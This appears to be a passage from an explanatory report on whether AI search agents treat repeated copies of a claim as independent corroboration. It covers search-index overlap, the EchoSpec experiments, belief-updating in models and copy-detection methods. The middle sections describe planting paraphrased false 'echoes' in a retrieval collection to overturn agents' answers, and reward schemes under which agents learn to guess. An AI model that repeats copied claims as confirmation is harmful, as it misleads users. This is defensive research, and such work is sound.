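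Grossman and colleagues compared SerpAPI's results with those in a normal browser using rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to results near the top of the list. On 100 queries, the average overlap for ordinary search results was 0.79 between SerpAPI and the browser, and 0.81 between two collections through SerpAPI. An agent that checked a Google result through SerpAPI would therefore do little more than repeat its search.

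It is harder to find out which index an AI assistant uses. Google's products are the clearest case, since AI Overviews are part of Google Search and developers can have Gemini search through Google. Copilot uses the same crawler as Bing, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Anthropic, which makes Claude, added Brave Search to its public list of subprocessors in March 2025, and Brave has its own index. By early 2025, Perplexity had made its crawler's name public, but the names of DeepSeek's and Grok's crawlers were not publicly known. An assistant with a named crawler may also get results from another company.

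OpenAI only partly discloses where ChatGPT's search results come from. Its launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT search*, said that ChatGPT used outside search providers and content supplied directly by partners. Its publisher partners include the Associated Press and Reuters, so one agency story could reach ChatGPT both from the agency and through a newspaper's reprint. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT search*, explains that ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries and may send more after seeing the first results. That explanation refers only to "other search providers", though OpenAI names Bing as a service that may receive queries from business and university workspaces. An agent could not work out from these statements which provider had returned a particular page.

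Peec, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI search, says in *ChatGPT search result providers* that an investigation in September 2026 found that ChatGPT combines its own index with at least eight outside providers. Peec says that some of these scrape Google's results. It bases its list on data visible in ChatGPT's server responses and on public confirmations, but OpenAI's statements do not confirm the list. If Peec is right, a page that ChatGPT finds may have come from Google's index, in which case an agent that then searched Google would not be checking the first result against a different index.

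### How much do the results overlap?

Researchers can compare the sources that search tools return without knowing which index each tool uses. Grossman and colleagues ran the largest page-by-page comparison. On 7 and 8 December 2025, they sent 11,500 queries to Google Search and to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Gemini set to search through Google, and recorded any AI Overview that appeared. The queries included real searches, shopping questions, debate topics and requests for local services. All three systems returned sources for 7,439 of the queries, and the researchers compared the full page addresses of those sources. They ran a separate sample of 100 queries twice to see how much each system's results changed between runs.

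| Lists compared | Average Jaccard overlap of page addresses |
|---|---|
| Google Search, two runs | 0.78 |
| AI Overviews, two runs | 0.66 |
| Gemini, two runs | 0.46 |
| Google Search and AI Overviews | 0.18 |
| Google Search and Gemini | 0.16 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.11 |

Two lists of ten pages that share three pages have an overlap of about 0.18. The different systems therefore shared few pages, far fewer than chance variation between runs would explain. But all three belong to Google and search through it, so a low overlap is poor evidence that two tools use different indexes.

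Some of the difference comes from rules about which pages a system may cite. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including Reuters, the BBC and CNN, that appeared regularly in the other two systems' results. All 21 had opted out through a crawler setting that lets publishers keep their pages out of Gemini's answers. If Gemini reported a Reuters story, it would have to cite another site's version. Google Search could return the original, so the two lists would show different addresses for the same reporting.

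In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues compared websites instead of single pages. They made 1,000 queries by combining 100 question templates, such as a request for the ten best products of some kind, with ten consumer topics. They measured the Jaccard overlap between the domains that each AI system cited and those in Google's top ten results. The overlap averaged 4.0% for GPT-4o, 11.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 15.2% for Perplexity Sonar Pro. GPT-4o and Google shared no domains for more than half of the queries.

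These figures may not carry over to questions with a single correct answer. Many pages rank laptops or airlines, and a search tool can choose almost any of them. Grossman and colleagues also found some of their lowest overlaps on shopping queries. In a second test by Chen and colleagues, overlap with Google rose by three to four percentage points for most systems on questions about lesser-known brands, probably because fewer sites discuss them. A search for one batch of tablets is narrower still, so different tools may well return the same few pages.

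A third comparison looked at content as well as web addresses. In *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) ran 4,606 queries in September 2025 on Google Search and four AI search systems from Google and OpenAI, and compared results for the queries that every system answered. On average, 53% of the domains that AI Overviews used were missing from Google's top ten results, and 27% were missing from the top 100.

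They then had a language model list the topics that came up across all the answers to a query and check which ones each system covered. Google's ordinary results covered 78% of them and AI Overviews 74%, although the topics often differed. GPT-4o covered 71% when it could decide whether to search, and it consulted an average of only 0.4 pages per query. It must have taken most of that content from its training data, which may include the same pages that the other systems found. Similar answers can therefore come from shared material even when they cite almost no sources.

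The size of the overlap depends heavily on what researchers count. *Answer Bubbles* reports that AI Overviews and ordinary Google Search share 68% of their 100 most-cited domains, while Grossman and colleagues found an overlap of only 0.18 between the pages the two return for a query. Both findings can be right, because two systems may rely on the same large sites overall and still choose different pages for each question.

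Overlap between companies' citations also varies. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) found that of the 528 pages ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity cited on one day in June, 509 were cited by only one of the four. But in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Google's AI search and Grok shared eight of their ten most-cited domains. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that models from the same provider tend to cite similar news sites, so switching between two OpenAI models is likely to add fewer new outlets than switching to another company's model.

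Researchers disagree on whether AI search favours well-known sites. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews and Gemini were less likely than ordinary Google Search to return popular websites. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026), which covered 24,000 queries across 243 countries, found the opposite for AI Overviews, and also found less variety in the text of their answers. Both findings are weak evidence about whether search results share an origin, because a famous newspaper may be reprinting an agency story and an obscure site may be publishing its own measurements.

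### Different addresses, same origin

Two search tools can cite different pages and agree without providing separate evidence, because a page's address shows where it was published, not where its claims came from. Suppose 20 outlets publish the same agency story, and one search tool returns ten of them while another returns the other ten. The two lists would have a Jaccard overlap of 0, whether the agent compared pages or domains, but all 20 results would rest on one reporter's work.

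Now suppose that both tools return the same three pages, and that each page's writer investigated the claim separately. The overlap is 1, but the agent has three origins. The second search is redundant, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from the three pages, so the odds that the claim is true should stay where they were after the first search.

*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) gives a rule for agents that keep records of their evidence. Two pieces of evidence count as independent only if each traces back to at least one accepted origin and they share no origin. Different addresses or wording don't make them independent. Applying the rule requires a record of where each piece came from, which a list of search results doesn't provide.

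None of the overlap studies traced the claims on the cited pages back to their origins, so they don't show how many origins an agent typically gets from ten results. Metales and colleagues come closest to measuring this directly, but they studied news articles in an archive, not search results. They also stress that their groups show which texts are alike, not who copied from whom.

To measure directly how often search results share an origin, a researcher would trace each page an agent received for a claim back to whoever first established or asserted it. *Infini-News* (2026), a searchable archive of 1.3 billion news articles, could help with the news pages. It deliberately keeps duplicates, so a researcher could look up a sentence from a search result and see which other outlets had published it. But it matches exact strings of words, so it would miss a paraphrase or a number copied into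 a new sentence.

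## Do search agents mistake repetition for confirmation?

In tests, search agents often mistake repetition for confirmation, partly because copies of a claim make them more likely to accept it. Copies also push the original out of the search results, and agents tend to stop searching once they have seen an answer.

Zhou and colleagues reported this problem in *Evidence Laundering* (2026), a paper on deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. According to a summary of the paper in *ECHOSPEC* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026), the agents treated paraphrased copies of one false claim as independent support. Zhou and colleagues reduced the effect with a "provenance gate", a filter that finds pages built on the same writing skeleton and merges them into one.

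Yang and colleagues then studied smaller agents, most of them trained by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat the attempts that earned a reward. Search agents usually earn the reward for giving the right answer, regardless of how they found it.

### Eight copies against one original

The experiment used questions that take several steps to answer, such as when the architect William Flannery's employer entered the publishing business. An agent must first learn that Flannery worked for William Randolph Hearst, then find the passage that gives 1887 as the year Hearst entered publishing. Yang and colleagues call that Wikipedia passage the primary evidence, although Wikipedia mostly repeats other sources. The passage stayed in the collection, where the search tool could still return it.

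The collection held 21 million passages of about 100 words each from English Wikipedia. Each search returned three passages, and an agent could search at most four times. The researchers added one, three or eight paraphrased echoes of a false answer (1890, in Hearst's case). As a control, they added the same texts with the correct answer in place of the false one. The 1,114 questions were in two sets, and each set's echoes came from a different language model.

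The researchers took the questions an agent had answered correctly without echoes and measured how often it switched to the false answer when echoes were added. They call this share deference. With a single echo, deference was 29 to 48% for Search-R1, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, and three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. *DRNOISE* (2026) also found that one misleading document can be enough to override good evidence. With eight echoes, deference was 58 to 73% across the wider group of models and agents. Model size made little difference. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 deferred on 63% of questions, and the 7-billion-parameter version on 61%.

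These percentages describe a minority of the questions. The 7-billion-parameter version answered only 17% of one set and 19% of the other correctly before the researchers added anything, so its deference was measured on roughly 200 questions. The agents were also weak at the task, and a stronger agent might have had more reason to doubt the repeated claims.

Echoes of the correct answer raised accuracy from between 17 and 26% to between 48 and 57%, while eight false echoes lowered it to between 5 and 9%. Yet the agents behaved much the same in both cases. Search-R1 made 2.49 searches per question on the original collection and about 1.9 with eight echoes of either kind. It stopped searching once a passage stated an answer, whether or not the answer was right. A developer who tested such an agent only on topics where the copied claims are true would see repetition improve its accuracy.

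### Crowded out or persuaded?

Yang and colleagues then separated the runs in which an agent had retrieved the primary evidence from those in which it had not. They did this for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and two versions of it that they had trained themselves.

| Runs on questions answered correctly without echoes | One echo | Eight echoes |
|---|---|---|
| Share that retrieved the primary evidence | 53–72% | 20–31% |
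| Deference where the agent retrieved it | 27–39% | 25–34% |
| Deference where the agent missed it | 52–66% | 70–85% |

They conclude that search agents weigh evidence well once they have it but fail to gather enough of it. Eight echoes can fill the results of two searches and most of a third, and many agents have stopped searching by then.

The figures support much of this, but agents that retrieved the right passage still gave the false answer about three times in ten. The runs that retrieved it were also not a random sample. They may have involved easier questions, or an agent that kept searching because it already doubted the echoes. Among agents that missed the passage, deference rose with the number of echoes. Some of that rise could come from echoes displacing other useful passages, such as the article on Flannery, but some could come from agents finding a claim more convincing when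 more sources repeat it.

In a further test, Yang and colleagues made Search-R1 complete at least three searches by intercepting any earlier answer, and they kept the search tool from returning a passage twice. With eight echoes, the agent found the primary evidence on 29.5% of all questions, up from 14.0% in an ordinary run under the same no-repeat rule, but deference fell only from 64.4% to 55.5%. The extra searching reduced deference much more when there was only one echo, from 40.3% to 20.2%.

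Part of the reason is what the agent searched for. One question was who wrote a song performed by Brandi Carlile. The correct answer is Phil Hanseroth, but the echoes named his twin and bandmate, Tim. After reading them, Search-R1 used its second search to look up "Tim Hanseroth", found that he was a songwriter for Carlile, and gave his name as the answer. The second result was true and came from elsewhere, but it would have been the same whichever twin wrote the song. It therefore could not have contradicted the echoes and, by the definition used so far, did not corroborate them.

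Yang and colleagues found that agents forced to search more still deferred to the eight echoes after retrieving the primary evidence. This seems to conflict with their claim that agents overrule eight echoes as reliably as one. Together, the findings suggest that an agent must both find the original and give it more weight than the copies, and that more searching alone only partly helps it find the original. Raising the search limit from four to eight made no difference, because Search-R1 still stopped after about two searches.

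### Training an agent to look past the copies

Ordinary training gives an agent little reason to do either. It usually rewards exact matches, with one point for the right answer and none for anything else. Admitting ignorance therefore scores the same as a wrong guess, so the agent loses nothing by guessing. Yang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model this way and tested it on questions whose primary evidence they had deleted. Within 100 training steps, the share of these questions it declined to answer fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%. Search-R1 also deferred to echoes slightly more often than the model it was trained from.

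EchoSpec, their alternative, starts from five changes to the collection, each with a known right response:

- Paraphrases of the primary evidence leave the answer as it was.
- Echoes of a false answer leave it as it was.
- Echoes of the true answer also leave it as it was.
- An edit to the primary evidence changes the answer to the edited one.
- Deleting the primary evidence means that the agent should decline to answer.

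The true and false echoes are worded identically except for the answer, so an agent cannot tell them apart by style or by counting copies. To do well in all five conditions, it has to look for the passage behind the claim.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes shows, and untrained agents rarely searched past the first echoes, so the first stage gives them examples to imitate. The researchers ran a larger model on the altered collections. They gave it a note naming the articles that led to the answer, and told it to search for the people and things in the question instead of the echo's claim. They kept a run only if the model found the primary evidence and answered correctly, or if the evidence was missing and the model declined to answer after at least three searches. Each article named in the note also had to appear in the model's search results or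 in the question before the model searched for it. The researchers discarded runs that mentioned the note, removed the note from the rest, and trained the smaller model on the remaining 3,582.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with a different reward.

| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers correctly after retrieving the primary evidence | +1 |
| Declines when the researchers have deleted the evidence | +1 |
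| Answers correctly without retrieving the evidence | +0.25 |
| Declines when the evidence was available | 0 |
| Answers wrongly | −0.1 |

If the agent has retrieved the available evidence and its answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is p − 0.1(1 − p) for answering and zero for declining. Answering is therefore better when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. In general, a penalty of λ for a wrong answer puts the threshold at λ/(1 + λ). If the agent has only seen echoes, the reward for a correct answer falls from 1 to 0.25, and the threshold rises to about 29%. An exact-match reward has no penalty for wrong answers, so the threshold is zero.

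A threshold of 9% is low for most uses. A pharmacy, for example, would not want an answer about a recall that is 90% likely to be wrong. Raising the threshold to 50% would require a penalty equal to the reward. In training runs without the first stage, Yang and colleagues found that raising the penalty from 0 to 0.2 increased the share of questions the agent declined when the evidence had been deleted from 31.3% to 44.9%, but lowered its accuracy on the unaltered collection from 24.7% to 20.9%.

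The agent also receives a bonus for retrieving the primary evidence and a smaller one for retrieving the articles that lead to it. These bonuses depend on what the agent finds, not on what it answers, so they encourage searching without changing the threshold.

One detail of the training method nearly cancelled the effect of the penalty's size. A common procedure compares several attempts at the same question and scores each by subtracting the group's average reward from its own, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of six attempts decline to answer and four are wrong. The two that declined score 1.41 and the four wrong ones score −0.71 whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.1 or 10, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the penalty's size. With this procedure and a penalty of only 0.1, the agents soon declined 61 to 79% of questions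 that had an answer. Yang and colleagues therefore subtract the average but don't divide by the standard deviation.

### What the training changed

On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, EchoSpec cut deference to eight echoes from 58.8% to 28.9%. The trained agent retrieved the primary evidence on 25.8% of all questions, up from 7.1%, and its accuracy with eight false echoes present rose from 5.5% to 16.7%.

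The forced version of Search-R1 found the primary evidence slightly more often than EchoSpec, on 29.5% of questions, yet deferred almost twice as often. EchoSpec's lower deference must therefore come largely from how the agent uses its search results. When the trained agent had the primary evidence, it deferred to eight echoes in 5.6% of cases on one set of questions and 13.0% on the other, compared with 30.8% for the untrained model across both.

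Most of the improvement seems to come from the examples. Deference stayed at 69.4% without the first stage. It was 47.2% with the first stage alone and 28.9% after both. When the 7-billion-parameter model learned from its own examples instead of the 32-billion-parameter model's, deference after both stages was 51.5%. When the larger model supplied the examples, the smaller reward for an unsupported answer and the bonus for finding evidence each made little difference to deference. The penalty for wrong answers also had little effect on deference, but without it the agent declined to answer about half as often when the evidence was gone.

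The agent may have learned to recognize how echoes are written, as well as to check sources. It deferred to eight echoes in 19.0% of cases when they came from the language model that also wrote the training echoes, and in 38.8% when they came from an unfamiliar one. The gap was widest where the agent missed the primary evidence, with rates of 31.9% and 57.0%. Yang and colleagues accept that familiar phrasing helps it to decline. The agent could not, however, use style to separate true echoes from false ones.

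The trained Qwen2.5 agent was also only somewhat more likely to decline a question when evidence was missing: it declined 37.6% of questions when the researchers had deleted the evidence and 27.8% when they had not, a difference of 9.8 percentage points. A version trained from Llama 3.1, another open model, did better, at 52.5% and 25.0%, a difference of 27.5 points. The difference matters more than either rate because an agent that frequently declines will score well on the deleted cases even if it doesn't notice that evidence is missing.

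### Filters that act on the search results

A developer who cannot retrain the model will have to filter what it retrieves. Yang and colleagues tried several such defences on the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. All the figures in this table are for eight false echoes.

| Defence | Deference | Found the primary evidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
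| Prompt telling the agent to be careful | 61.0% | 7.9% | 4.7% |
| Near-duplicate removal | 63.0% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Provenance gate | 59.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| MADAM-RAG | 48.4% | 7.0% | 2.8% |
| TrustRAG | 22.8% | 11.4% | 9.4% |
| EchoSpec | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% |
| EchoSpec with TrustRAG | 12.8% | 29.4% | 19.0% |

The prompt, near-duplicate removal and the provenance gate made no useful difference. Near-duplicate removal relies on shared wording, so it misses paraphrases, just as the program that Metales and colleagues used on news articles missed machine-written rewrites. The gate that worked for Zhou and colleagues needs pages with a common skeleton, which these echoes lacked. Its failure here shows how much their result depended on the kind of copies tested, but doesn't contradict it. Bara proved that the content of reports cannot in general reveal a shared origin, so no filter of this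 kind can work in every case.

MADAM-RAG has several instances of a model debate the documents that the agent retrieved. It lowered deference to a single echo from 41.9% to 7.4%, but it also declined to answer 76% of questions even when the collection contained no echoes. It was much less effective against eight echoes. The instances can only debate the passages they are given, which seldom included the one that mattered.

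TrustRAG, which groups similar passages and drops the groups it flags as planted, had the lowest deference of any single method, below EchoSpec. But removing the echoes doesn't bring back the results they displaced. On the Hearst question, TrustRAG removed the echoes, but the agent had no results left about Hearst's start in publishing and gave up. Giving up is better than answering 1890, but EchoSpec found the right answer far more often than TrustRAG did.

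Clustering is also weak against a single echo, which forms no cluster. TrustRAG lowered deference to one echo only from 41.9% to 35.4%. It also discards true copies. With eight echoes of the correct answer in the collection, it cut accuracy from 51.7% to 25.1% on one set of questions and from 42.5% to 20.8% on the other. Whether that is a loss depends on what one wants from the agent, since the extra correct answers rested on unsupported claims. But TrustRAG also slightly reduced accuracy when the extra copies paraphrased the primary evidence.

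The ranking of the two methods changed with the search tool. Under BM25, an older search tool that matches words instead of meanings, deference to eight echoes was 33.4% with TrustRAG and 25.1% with EchoSpec.

### Repeated claims inside the context

Search determines which claims an agent sees. Other studies give a model a claim directly and measure how far it shifts the model's answer. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) reports more than ten million such trials on twelve models.

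Their central result concerns how much of its earlier opinion a model keeps. In their law, the model doesn't simply multiply its earlier odds by a likelihood ratio, as Bayes' theorem requires. It first raises those odds to a power w and then multiplies by a factor for the new claim:

new odds = (earlier odds)^w × effect of the claim

A Bayesian gives its prior belief a weight, w, of 1. Every value that Kawada and Kellis measured was below 1, and values on arithmetic problems ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. The model therefore discounts what it already believed before it adds the new claim. The discount was larger when the claim came from a tool than when a user stated the same value, which is a concern for agents that rely on tools.

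Suppose an agent thinks the correct expiry date is 20 times as likely as a particular wrong one, then reads a page that gives the wrong date, with a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of that date. A Bayesian would still favour the correct date by 5 to 1. With a w of 0.4, the earlier odds shrink to about 3.3 to 1, and the page moves them to 1.2 to 1 in favour of the wrong date.

Kawada and Kellis also found that successive messages are sub-additive, meaning that two have less than twice the effect of one. In the example, if the law applies afresh to each page, a second page with the same date raises the odds in favour of the wrong date to 4.3 to 1, and a third raises them to 7.2 to 1. With more pages, the odds level off near 10 to 1. Each copy counts for less than the one before because the model retains only part of its earlier information, not because it is sensitive to shared origins. The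 discount would be the same if every page had its own origin. A Bayesian who knew that the later pages were copies would have stayed at 5 to 1 for the correct date throughout.

So the conflict with EchoSpec is smaller than it first appears. Diminishing effects fit its finding that eight echoes were no more persuasive than one when the agent also had the primary evidence. But the claim that agents weigh evidence well once they have it is hard to reconcile with the results of Kawada and Kellis, who had models check a proposed answer in one trial and use it in another. Models adopted 93 to 100% of the answers they had correctly rejected on logic problems, and up to 99.4% on some scientific problems. These trials involved no searching, so they don't measure how often an agent would have found the better evidence.

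They also found that a model accepts a wrong answer more readily if it was already likely to give that answer itself. This matters for corroboration because the web now holds many machine-written pages. If a page comes from a model with similar training, its mistakes may be the ones the agent would have made, and the agent will take the match between the page and its own guess as confirmation. Counting web pages more carefully would not catch this, because one of the two "sources" is the agent's own memory.

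Telling a model where its evidence came from may not be enough either. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) tests models on medical claims by giving them an initial set of evidence and two possible additions, with details of the publications, and asking them to choose the addition that brings independent evidence. A follow-up report or a subgroup analysis of a trial already in the set doesn't qualify, even though it is a separate publication. The paper concludes that models give too much credit to evidence from the same trial, even when they recognise that two papers share one.

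Repeating a statement also makes it seem truer to people, a finding psychologists have reported since the 1970s and call the illusory truth effect. Yang and colleagues cite a study by Fazio and others (2015), *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, and the overturned answers in the EchoSpec experiment were likewise ones the agent had been able to get right. The comparison is limited, because a volunteer who rates a list of statements is reacting to familiarity, whereas much of the damage to search agents came from passages they never saw.

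### From a fixed Wikipedia to the open web

All the EchoSpec figures come from open models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters, several generations behind the research systems companies now sell. The collection was fixed, and every question had one known passage that settled it. On the live web, rankings change, sites compete for the top places, and many questions need evidence from several documents. Each search also returned only three short passages, so eight copies can easily crowd out everything else. With five passages per search, the trained agent found the primary evidence on 34.8% of questions, up from 25.8%, but Search-R1 deferred to eight echoes just as much.

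Evidence about larger agents points the same way but does not settle how strong the effect is. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (Sharma and Suchdev, 2026) cites a finding from DeepHalluBench, a test of deep research agents, that the agents favoured evidence they found early or repeatedly. These two habits are hard to separate because a widely copied claim will usually also be the first one an agent finds, so an agent that trusted whatever came first would appear to be counting copies. An experiment could separate them by placing the copies after the original, or by putting a single false page at the top of the results and copies of a different claim below it.

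*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) traces how early evidence could influence a long report. What an agent has read affects its next queries, which documents it chooses and when it stops, and once it stops, it can't find evidence that would have changed its conclusion. Its report may then summarise the documents it read faithfully and still lean a different way from the evidence that was available. The report alone can't show which of these steps caused the lean, so the study audits the searches themselves, in 108 pairs of runs.

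Commercial agents also differ in whether they open the pages they find. Sharma and Suchdev had two agents each compare Microsoft and Alphabet 18 times. The one built on an OpenAI model opened official documents and searched within them. The one built on an Anthropic model had a tool for opening pages but never used it, and wrote all its reports from search results. The study included no false claims and only one task, so it can't be used to tell which agent is easier to mislead. But an agent that works only from search results depends on the search engine to include the original source, and in the EchoSpec experiment eight echoes usually kept the original out of the results.

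## How can an agent find out whether two sources are independent?

An agent can compare the mistakes two sources make across many facts, or trace one claim from each source back to its origin. Comparing mistakes suits a data agent with two large tables that share many rows, while tracing suits a search agent with a few web pages and a single date to check.

### Why shared mistakes suggest copying

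A teacher marking a multiple-choice test should suspect copying if two pupils share several unusual wrong answers, but shared right answers are weak evidence of it. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009) use this comparison in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* to explain how to detect copying between databases. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava turned the idea into a calculation that same year in *Integrating Conflicting Data*. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) calls theirs the first Bayesian method for finding true values that accounts for copying.

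Suppose three websites list the expiry dates of the same five batches. The wrong dates are in bold.

| Batch | Correct date | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 2025 | March 2025 | March 2025 | March 2025 |
| 2 | May 2025 | May 2025 | May 2025 | May 2025 |
| 3 | July 2025 | July 2025 | July 2025 | **January 2025** |
| 4 | September 2025 | **February 2026** | **February 2026** | September 2025 |
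| 5 | November 2025 | **June 2025** | **June 2025** | November 2025 |

Assume, as in the earlier example with ten possible dates, that each site is right 80% of the time and that a mistaken site is equally likely to give any of the nine wrong dates. Assume also that a site that copies takes 80% of its dates from the other site and finds the rest itself. For each batch, the agent compares how likely the two sites' entries would be if one had copied the other with how likely they would be if the sites were independent.

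| Two sites' entries for one batch | Chance if independent | Chance if one copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same correct date | 64% | 76.8% | 1.2 |
| Same wrong date | 0.44% | 16.1% | 36 |
| Different dates | 35.6% | 7.1% | 0.2 |

Two independent sites are both wrong 4% of the time and give the same wrong date in a ninth of those cases, so they share a wrong date 0.44% of the time. If one site copies the other, they share a wrong date whenever the original is wrong (20%) and the copier uses that date (80%), which happens 16% of the time. There is also a small chance that both have the same wrong date without copying.

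The agent multiplies the ratios for all five batches. Sites A and B share three correct dates and two wrong ones, so their combined ratio is about 2,260. If the agent initially put the chance of copying at 20% (odds of 1 to 4), the odds rise to 566 to 1, a probability of 99.8%. If all five shared dates had been correct, the ratio would have been only 2.5 and the probability 38%. Sites A and C share two correct dates and differ on three, which makes copying very unlikely (0.3%).

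Shared errors are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers, and counting agreements would miss this difference. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) gives an example about US state capitals. Two sources that agree on four correct capitals have a 79% chance of being independent, barely below the 80% assumed at the start. Two other sources also agree on four capitals, but three of these are wrong, including Miami for Florida, and the chance that these sources are independent is 0.004%.

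### When the agent doesn't know which values are wrong

The calculation for the five batches used the correct dates, which an agent usually doesn't have. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, deal with this by estimating three things in turn. Their program starts by assuming that all sources are equally accurate. It estimates which sources copy, then works out which values are probably true, giving less weight to votes that look copied. From those values it estimates how accurate each source is, and it gives accurate sources more weight in the next round. It repeats these steps until the accuracies stop changing. (They sometimes never do, because the program keeps switching between two answers, and then it has to stop anyway.)

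This loop goes wrong when it has only the three websites. If every date in the table starts out equally likely to be right, the first estimate of the chance of copying between A and B is 52%. B then counts for about 0.58 of a vote, so the wrong dates for batches 4 and 5 outscore C's correct ones by 1.58 to 1. A and B now look accurate and their shared errors look correct, so the estimated chance of copying falls to about 27% in the next round.

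If a fourth site lists all five dates correctly, a simple majority vote would be tied on batches 4 and 5, but the loop favours the correct dates by about 1.9 votes to 1.6. The dates that A and B share now look like errors, so the estimated chance of copying rises to about 80%, and B's vote counts for even less. The method can therefore correct a majority made up of copies, but it needs enough independent sources to start identifying the errors.

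Dong and colleagues tested a method that allows for copying between sources. They used 24,364 listings of computer-science books from 877 online bookstores, which often disagreed about who had written a book. For 100 randomly chosen books, they checked the results against the names on the cover. A simple majority vote found the right authors for 71% of the books. Allowing for each store's accuracy raised this to 79%, allowing for copying raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. The stores that others copied most were not especially reliable. A vote among just the ten most-copied stores was right for 58% of the books.

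### Where comparing mistakes fails

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that copying from an accurate source leaves few shared errors to reveal it. In the example, a site that copied five correct dates would keep about 70% of its vote. This does no harm until the site copies a mistake, and its vote then counts as support for that mistake. Reposts of a regulator's notices are likely to have this problem because the notices are usually right.

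The basic method also assumes that all copying is direct, and it treats each pair of sources separately. If two sites both copy a third, they look as if they copy each other too. The last site the program considers then loses weight twice, once for each of the other two. If copying seems certain, its vote counts for 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, even though it found a fifth of its dates itself. Li, Dong and colleagues mention extensions that distinguish direct copying from copying through a shared or intermediate source.

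Two sources that share only a few facts give an agent little evidence of whether one copied the other. Suppose the agent can compare only one date across two sites. Both give the same date, and the agent thinks that date is as likely to be right as one other date. Under the assumptions above, the match raises the chance of copying only from 20% to 26%. In the bookstore test, Dong and colleagues looked for copying only between stores that had at least ten books in common, which left 2,916 of about 385,000 pairs.

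A copier that updates late may also look independent, as Berti-Equille and colleagues warn. After the correction to the Glenmark notice, a program that compared Community Pharmacy England's repost with Numark's outdated one would have taken the difference as evidence against copying, although both had copied the same notice.

The calculation can also mistake independent sites for copiers, for example when they all give last year's price, because it assumes that wrong values are spread evenly. Copy detection is consistent with Bara's proof that reports alone cannot, in general, reveal a shared origin, because it gets further only by adding many other facts and making assumptions about how sources err.

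### Tracing one claim to its origin

A search agent with one date to check has to find out where each page got it. It can do so in five steps:

1. Write down the exact claim, because a page may take different facts from different places.
2. Find the passage on each page that supports the claim, and follow any link or attribution to an earlier source. Repeat until the trail ends.
3. Compare publication dates. A page cannot have copied something that did not yet exist, but pages change, so the agent may need an edit history, as it would have for the "Brazilian aardvark".
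4. Identify the act that produced the information at the end of each trail, such as an interview, a measurement, a press release or the compiling of a dataset.
5. Group the sources that lead to the same act, and count the groups. List sources with no traceable origin separately, and don't add them to the count.

In the Glenmark recall, the claim to trace is the expiry date of batch 17231510A.

| Observation | Date given | Where the date came from | Origin |
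|---|---|---|---|
| MHRA's notice of 3 October | 30 November 2024 | Glenmark | Glenmark's message |
| Numark's repost | 30 November 2024 | MHRA's notice | Glenmark's message |
| Letter to Scotland's health service | 30 November 2024 | MHRA's notice | Glenmark's message |
| Boxes on the shelf | 31 December 2024 | Glenmark's packaging | Printing of the boxes |

Three documents contradict the boxes, but all three share one origin, so the agent has one origin on each side. Before the correction, it might have traced the documents only to the MHRA's notice, which would still have been enough to group them together. It could also have guessed that the regulator got the date from the manufacturer, since the manufacturer packs the tablets.

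The grouping would be different if the agent wanted to know whether there is a recall at all. The boxes would be no evidence either way, because Glenmark printed them months earlier, and the three documents would give the agent a single origin for the recall.

### How well can a model judge independence?

Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark that includes this kind of grouping. A judge model receives a question, the documents a search returned, and an agent's answer with its citations. It works through a series of checks, stops at the first one the answer fails, and labels the answer with that check's number.

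| Label | First check that the answer fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | A main claim cites a relevant document that exists |
| 2 | At least two cited sources support the claim |
| 3 | Those sources have at least two separate origins |
| 4 | The answer recognises any conflict between sources |
| 5 | It combines agreeing sources accurately, or explains which source takes which side |
| 6 | It weighs conflicting sources by authority, date and consistency |
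| 7 | None |

Under the third check, reposts, paraphrases and several searches of one dataset share an origin. Separate interviews, experiments and datasets have separate origins, even if they concern the same event. An original report and a later analysis also count as separate if the analysis adds its own checks. A page that only summarises other outlets' reports does not count as a separate origin.

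Parts of this rule could mislead a judge. It treats several channels of one organisation as a single origin, so a judge applying it literally would count the date on the boxes and Glenmark's later message as one origin. It also lists identical numbers as a sign of copying, but two accurate sources will give the same number, so a match on a correct value is weak evidence of copying, as the five-batch example shows.

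Zhao and colleagues applied the checks to 256 real answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All had passed Yuanbao's own test for correctness, but 85 (33.2%) failed the third check, more than failed any other. Almost every answer had passed when the researchers instead defined independence by counting different websites. The data are mostly in Chinese and come from one service, so the share that fails could be quite different elsewhere.

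To build the benchmark, they rewrote answers and added documents to real search results until they had enough examples of each kind of failure. Other language models and human experts checked the 1,160 cases in the final set. These reviewers worked from the documents in each case, so a judge that scores well agrees with careful readers but may still be wrong about where a page came from.

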